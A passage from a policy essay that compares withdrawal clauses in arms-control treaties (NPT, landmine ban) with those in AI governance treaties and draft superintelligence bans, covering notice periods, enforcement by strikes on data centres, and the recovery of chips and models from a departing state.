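An early exit is at least visible to everyone. Poland's neighbours know that it is no longer bound by the landmine ban, while Ukraine's legal position and its conduct are both in dispute. But a state that left the NPT in peacetime because it worried that it would be unable to leave later would alarm its rivals, and might provoke the attack it feared.

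The landmine ban gives little support to the last objection, that governments will refuse to join a treaty they cannot leave in wartime. It still has 162 parties, according to DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence*. The large military powers that stayed out, such as the United States, Russia and China, had reasons to keep their mines regardless of the exit clause.

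The NPT's history is better evidence for the objection. Italy and West Germany accepted the treaty partly because its exit clause was loose, and both might have stayed out if it had barred withdrawal in wartime.

A bar on withdrawal would also do less for nuclear inspections than for the landmine ban. The IAEA would keep its legal right to inspect, but that right has not got inspectors into Iran's bombed sites. More explicit rules for limited access in wartime might help more than a stricter exit clause. New START's exemption for single facilities and Article 76(d) of Iran's safeguards agreement are rules of this kind. Each can excuse a state from admitting inspectors to a dangerous place while keeping its other obligations in force.

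## Exit clauses in agreements and draft treaties on artificial intelligence

Researchers who want governments to limit AI have taken much of their treaty wording from arms control, including the extraordinary events clause. Two of their drafts also allow military strikes on a violator's data centres. Those drafts would therefore have to provide for the situation Iran has faced since June 2025, in which other states bomb a country that is under inspection.

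Most government agreements on AI are not binding. Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Marks Historic Global Push For Collaborative AI* (2026) reports that 88 countries and organisations backed the declaration, which is non-binding. The Paris Call of November 2026 is not a treaty either. Such declarations need no exit clause because a government can abandon them at any time.

At least two agreements on artificial intelligence are treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened the older one, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for signature in Vilnius. The newer one founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes as an independent intergovernmental body in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Xinhua reports in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI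 Cooperation Organization* (2026) that Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia were among the signatories.

### A convention that states can leave without giving reasons

Under Article 35 of the Council of Europe's convention, a party may leave "at any time" by notifying the organisation's Secretary General, and does not have to give reasons. Three months must pass after the notice arrives, and the exit takes effect on the first day of the following month. A notice that arrived on 31 January 2027 would take effect on 1 May, while one that arrived a day later would take effect on 1 June.

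The convention's final clauses do not mention war. A state at war would have little need to leave, because Article 3 puts national defence outside the convention and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. The remaining duties mostly concern keeping AI consistent with human rights and democracy. They would probably continue in wartime, as the International Law Commission presumes human rights treaties do.

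Each party to the convention sets up its own oversight bodies and reports to a conference of the parties, first within two years of joining. No international inspectors enforce the convention, so a departing state has nothing to hand back. The easy exit does little harm, because the convention is not meant to stop any state from building a system that its rivals fear.

### Two drafts and a recommendation

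Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed proposal for such a ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus.

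The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure computing work. It also requires states to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the monitoring.

Under Article XV, a state may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but it must give the technical body 12 months' notice. During that year, it must help the other parties ensure that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must either move its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines abroad, under control approved by the council, or permanently disable them.

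*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion version from If Anyone Builds It, has nearly identical articles on withdrawal and the use of force. Its council would have 15 members and take most decisions by majority vote. The draft is meant as an illustration, and its authors admit they are "not well-versed in international law".

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends terms for an agreement but does not draft the articles. The agreement would cap the computing power used in training, and the cap would last five years, with a possible extension of two. Extraordinary events would allow a member to leave on four months' notice.

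| Text | Who judges the reasons | Notice | Armed conflict | What the leaving state gives up | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | The leaving state | 3 months | No special rule | Nothing | Take the matter to the Security Council |
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody; it needs no reasons | 3 to 4 months | No rule on war; defence is outside its scope | Nothing | No special response |
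| Scher and colleagues, and the companion draft | The leaving state | 12 months | No rule on suspension or exit in war | Large chip clusters and chipmaking machines | Impose sanctions, sabotage or bomb AI projects, even after exit |
| Finke | Left open | 4 months | No rule proposed | Nothing specified | Left open |

The notice periods differ mainly because they protect different states. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to match the leading members. The fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months, so members would need to be free of the limit within that time to stay ahead. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues chose a year to protect the remaining members by giving them time to remove the departing state's chips.

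Four months' notice is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. The case for it also weakens if members can track chips in other countries, because they would then know about a rival before it started to build.

### What the drafters took from arms treaties

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the sources of many provisions. The opening ban follows Article I of the NPT. The rules on gathering chips in monitored facilities draw on START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. The short-notice "challenge inspections" draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also lists the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as sources.

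As precedents for withdrawal terms, Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an extraordinary events clause and requires 90 days' notice, and the Outer Space Treaty, which requires a year's notice. They could not readily find a precedent for making a withdrawing state give up its equipment. Finke attributes the extraordinary events clause to the NPT and the ABM Treaty, though the paper's appendix wrongly gives the NPT's notice period as six months.

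Article XV draws on the NPT more closely than the drafters mention in their notes on withdrawal. It repeats the treaty's language almost word for word, including the phrases "in exercising its national sovereignty" and "if it decides". The old dispute over whether anyone can review a state's reasons for leaving would therefore also apply to it.

But the draft omits two of the NPT's requirements for withdrawal. A withdrawing state does not have to notify the UN Security Council or identify the events that led to its decision. Without a statement of reasons, other members could hardly judge whether those events were related to the agreement or whether the state was acting in good faith. The drafters could easily add both requirements.

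### When force is the means of enforcement

Article XII of the MIRI draft permits "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, on "credible evidence" that it is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, a government must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop.

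Scher and colleagues consider this threat "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". They argue that governments which understood the danger would use force anyway, and that written rules could prevent abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. The strikes are an awkward precedent for a treaty that depends on inspections, because inspectors have not verified Iran's most highly enriched uranium since then.

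Articles IX to XV, which cover inspections, disputes, force and withdrawal, do not directly address whether an attacked member could suspend inspections. But members promise in Article XII not to "undertake reprisals or sanctions" over a measured Protective Action, and shutting out inspectors in response would probably count as a reprisal. The article also sets duties that apply while a strike is under way, which implies that the agreement stays in force between the attacker and its target.

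The International Law Commission's articles on war and treaties would support that reading, since they give priority to a treaty's own provisions on armed conflict. They would also apply directly, unlike in Iran's dispute with the IAEA, because this would be a treaty between states.

The draft gives an attacked state one good reason to admit inspectors, because an inspection could be the quickest way to end the bombing. A Protective Action must end as soon as the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped, a promise that nobody made to Iran.

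Other provisions would make an attacked state want to keep inspectors out. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, and "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Iranian politicians claim that inspections help their enemies choose targets. Under this draft, a country bombed by either power could make the same claim and cite the article that required the technical body to give its inspection data to the attacker.

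If the council orders a challenge inspection, a state must also open the suspected site within 24 hours. The article makes no exception for a site that is on fire or under attack. The clause on unusual circumstances in Iran's safeguards agreement handles such cases better.

An attacked member could probably leave. Bombing a country's data centres is an extraordinary event related to an AI treaty, and withdrawal is the exercise of a right rather than a reprisal. Other members might object that a state which agreed not to regard such strikes as provocative cannot then claim that one jeopardised its supreme interests, but this objection is weak because the exit clause refers to events and does not require wrongdoing.

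But leaving would gain the state very little. It would have to wait a year, give up its large chip clusters, and remain open to attack afterwards under Article XV(4). It would regain only its freedom to respond, because the promise not to retaliate binds only members. A government in that position might well prefer to stay in the treaty and keep inspectors out, as Iran has done even though the NPT lets it leave on much easier terms.

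The hardest case is a strike based on bad intelligence, since the credible evidence that Article XII requires can still be wrong. An innocent state could complain to the Executive Council, which reviews whether each action was necessary and proportionate. But if the council consisted only of the United States and China and decided by consensus, either could block a finding against itself. In the companion draft, an attacker would have at most one of 15 votes, and the council would have to report its review to a conference of all the parties.

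The promise against reprisals would not cover a strike that was not "measured". The victim could then argue that the attacker had committed a material breach, and could suspend the treaty towards that state alone. It might, for example, refuse American inspectors but still admit Chinese ones.

It is also doubtful that states could make such strikes lawful by treaty. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and asserts that self-defence may require pre-emptive action. Lawyers who reject that argument for the strikes on Iran would probably reject it here too, since training an AI model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues also cite Chapter VII of the Charter, but that chapter leaves decisions on force to the Security Council, whereas the draft's Article XII leaves them to a single government. Because the Charter overrides other treaties, an attacked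 state could still call the strike illegal and claim a right to defend itself.

Other writers expect states to attack AI projects without a treaty that authorises such attacks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states would deter one another from seeking dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage rival projects. A state attacked in this way would not have promised to refrain from reprisals. If it belonged to an AI treaty with an exit clause like the NPT's, it could cite the sabotage as its reason for leaving, much as Iran could cite the strikes of 2025 and 2026.

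### Three months and the pace of AI research

Three months may be much longer in AI than in nuclear engineering. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models plan research. On eight tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model, each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The study compared the computing time a model needed with the time needed by the best of the human experts who tried the same task.

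The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Among leading models this efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. If the trend continued, the growth during a notice period would be:

growth = 2^(notice period ÷ doubling time)

| Notice period | Growth in research efficiency | Range from the confidence interval | Growth in final scores |
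|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (NPT) | 2 times | 1.5 to 3.4 | 1.15 times |
| 4 months (Finke) | 2.5 times | 1.7 to 5.1 | 1.2 times |
| 12 months (Scher and colleagues) | 16 times | 5 to 133 | 1.8 times |

The last column shows another measure from the same study. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of each model's final result with the expert's, regardless of how much computing the model used. That measure doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. The models' speed at reaching a good result has improved much faster than the quality of their final results.

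The efficiency trend is a rough guide at best. The tasks were chosen because they give quick feedback, unlike much real research. The 12-month figure also extends a trend that is less than a year old. An agreement that banned large training runs would also slow the trend among its members. The table therefore applies mainly to a state outside the agreement, or to a departing member that ignored its duties during the notice period.

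For those states, the numbers support both sides of the argument about notice. A member that had to wait a year while an outside rival improved 16-fold would have good reason to want Finke's shorter notice period, but the remaining members would have just as much reason to fear what a departing state could do in a year with all its chips.

A second comparison is with the time a state needs to break the rules, which is the basis of the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting missing highly enriched uranium. The equivalent for AI is the time needed for a forbidden training run. The companion draft rates an H100 chip at 990 trillion operations per second. If a chip achieved half of that in practice, 10²⁴ operations would take about 23,400 chip-days:

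- 10,000 chips would reach the limit in a little over two days.
- 1,000 chips would take 23 days.
- 16 chips, the most a state could keep together without monitoring, would take four years.

Crossing that limit would not produce a superintelligence, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much computing by 2025, according to MIRI. But 100,000 chips could complete a run a hundred times larger than the limit in the same 23 days. A state that kept its chips and shut out the inspectors could therefore finish a large forbidden run within any of the proposed notice periods.

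Removing the chips matters more than the length of the notice. Article XV of the MIRI draft requires the handover during the 12 months but sets no earlier deadline, so a departing state could keep its chips until the last few weeks. If that state were the United States or China, it would also have a say in where the chips went, because the article does not take away its vote on the Executive Council.

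### What a departing state could keep

Chips in use are easier to find than enriched uranium. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 need about seven megawatts before cooling. Scher and colleagues point out that a site of that size has electrical substations and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Enriched uranium in a tunnel needs no power and gives off no such signal. A state could store chips in a warehouse unnoticed, but it could not train a large model with them there. Small clusters are harder to spot because 1,000 chips would use less than a megawatt.

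Chips are also hard to replace. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. A country that surrendered its chips could struggle to obtain more if the others cut off its supply. North Korea, by contrast, could fuel its reactor with uranium from its own mines.

Engineers might also be able to build chips that other states can switch off, which is impossible with uranium. Scher and colleagues suggest "mutual killswitches" in American and Chinese data centres, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. The main weakness of most proposals for taking back nuclear equipment is that they depend on the departing state's cooperation, and these devices would not. But either government could also use a kill switch as a weapon in an unrelated war, so both might refuse to install one.

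Trained models are the hardest to recover because a model is a set of computer files, and a state could hand over one copy and keep another. Article XV names chips and chipmaking machines. Its broader term, "ASI-enabling assets", might include models, but inspectors could hardly confirm that a government had deleted its last copy. The closest nuclear parallel is the electronic weapon designs that A. Q. Khan's network held. A large model is of little use without chips, just as a bomb design is useless without nuclear material. But running a model generally takes far fewer chips than training it, and the handover rule does not cover clusters of up to 16 H100s.

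These differences would also affect what an attack could achieve. Uranium buried under a bombed plant can still be used in a weapon if someone digs it out, so inspectors need to know where all of it is. Wrecked chips cannot train models, so inspectors would only have to look for those that survived or that the state had moved beforehand. Bombing the data centre would not destroy any copies of the models kept in another building or country.
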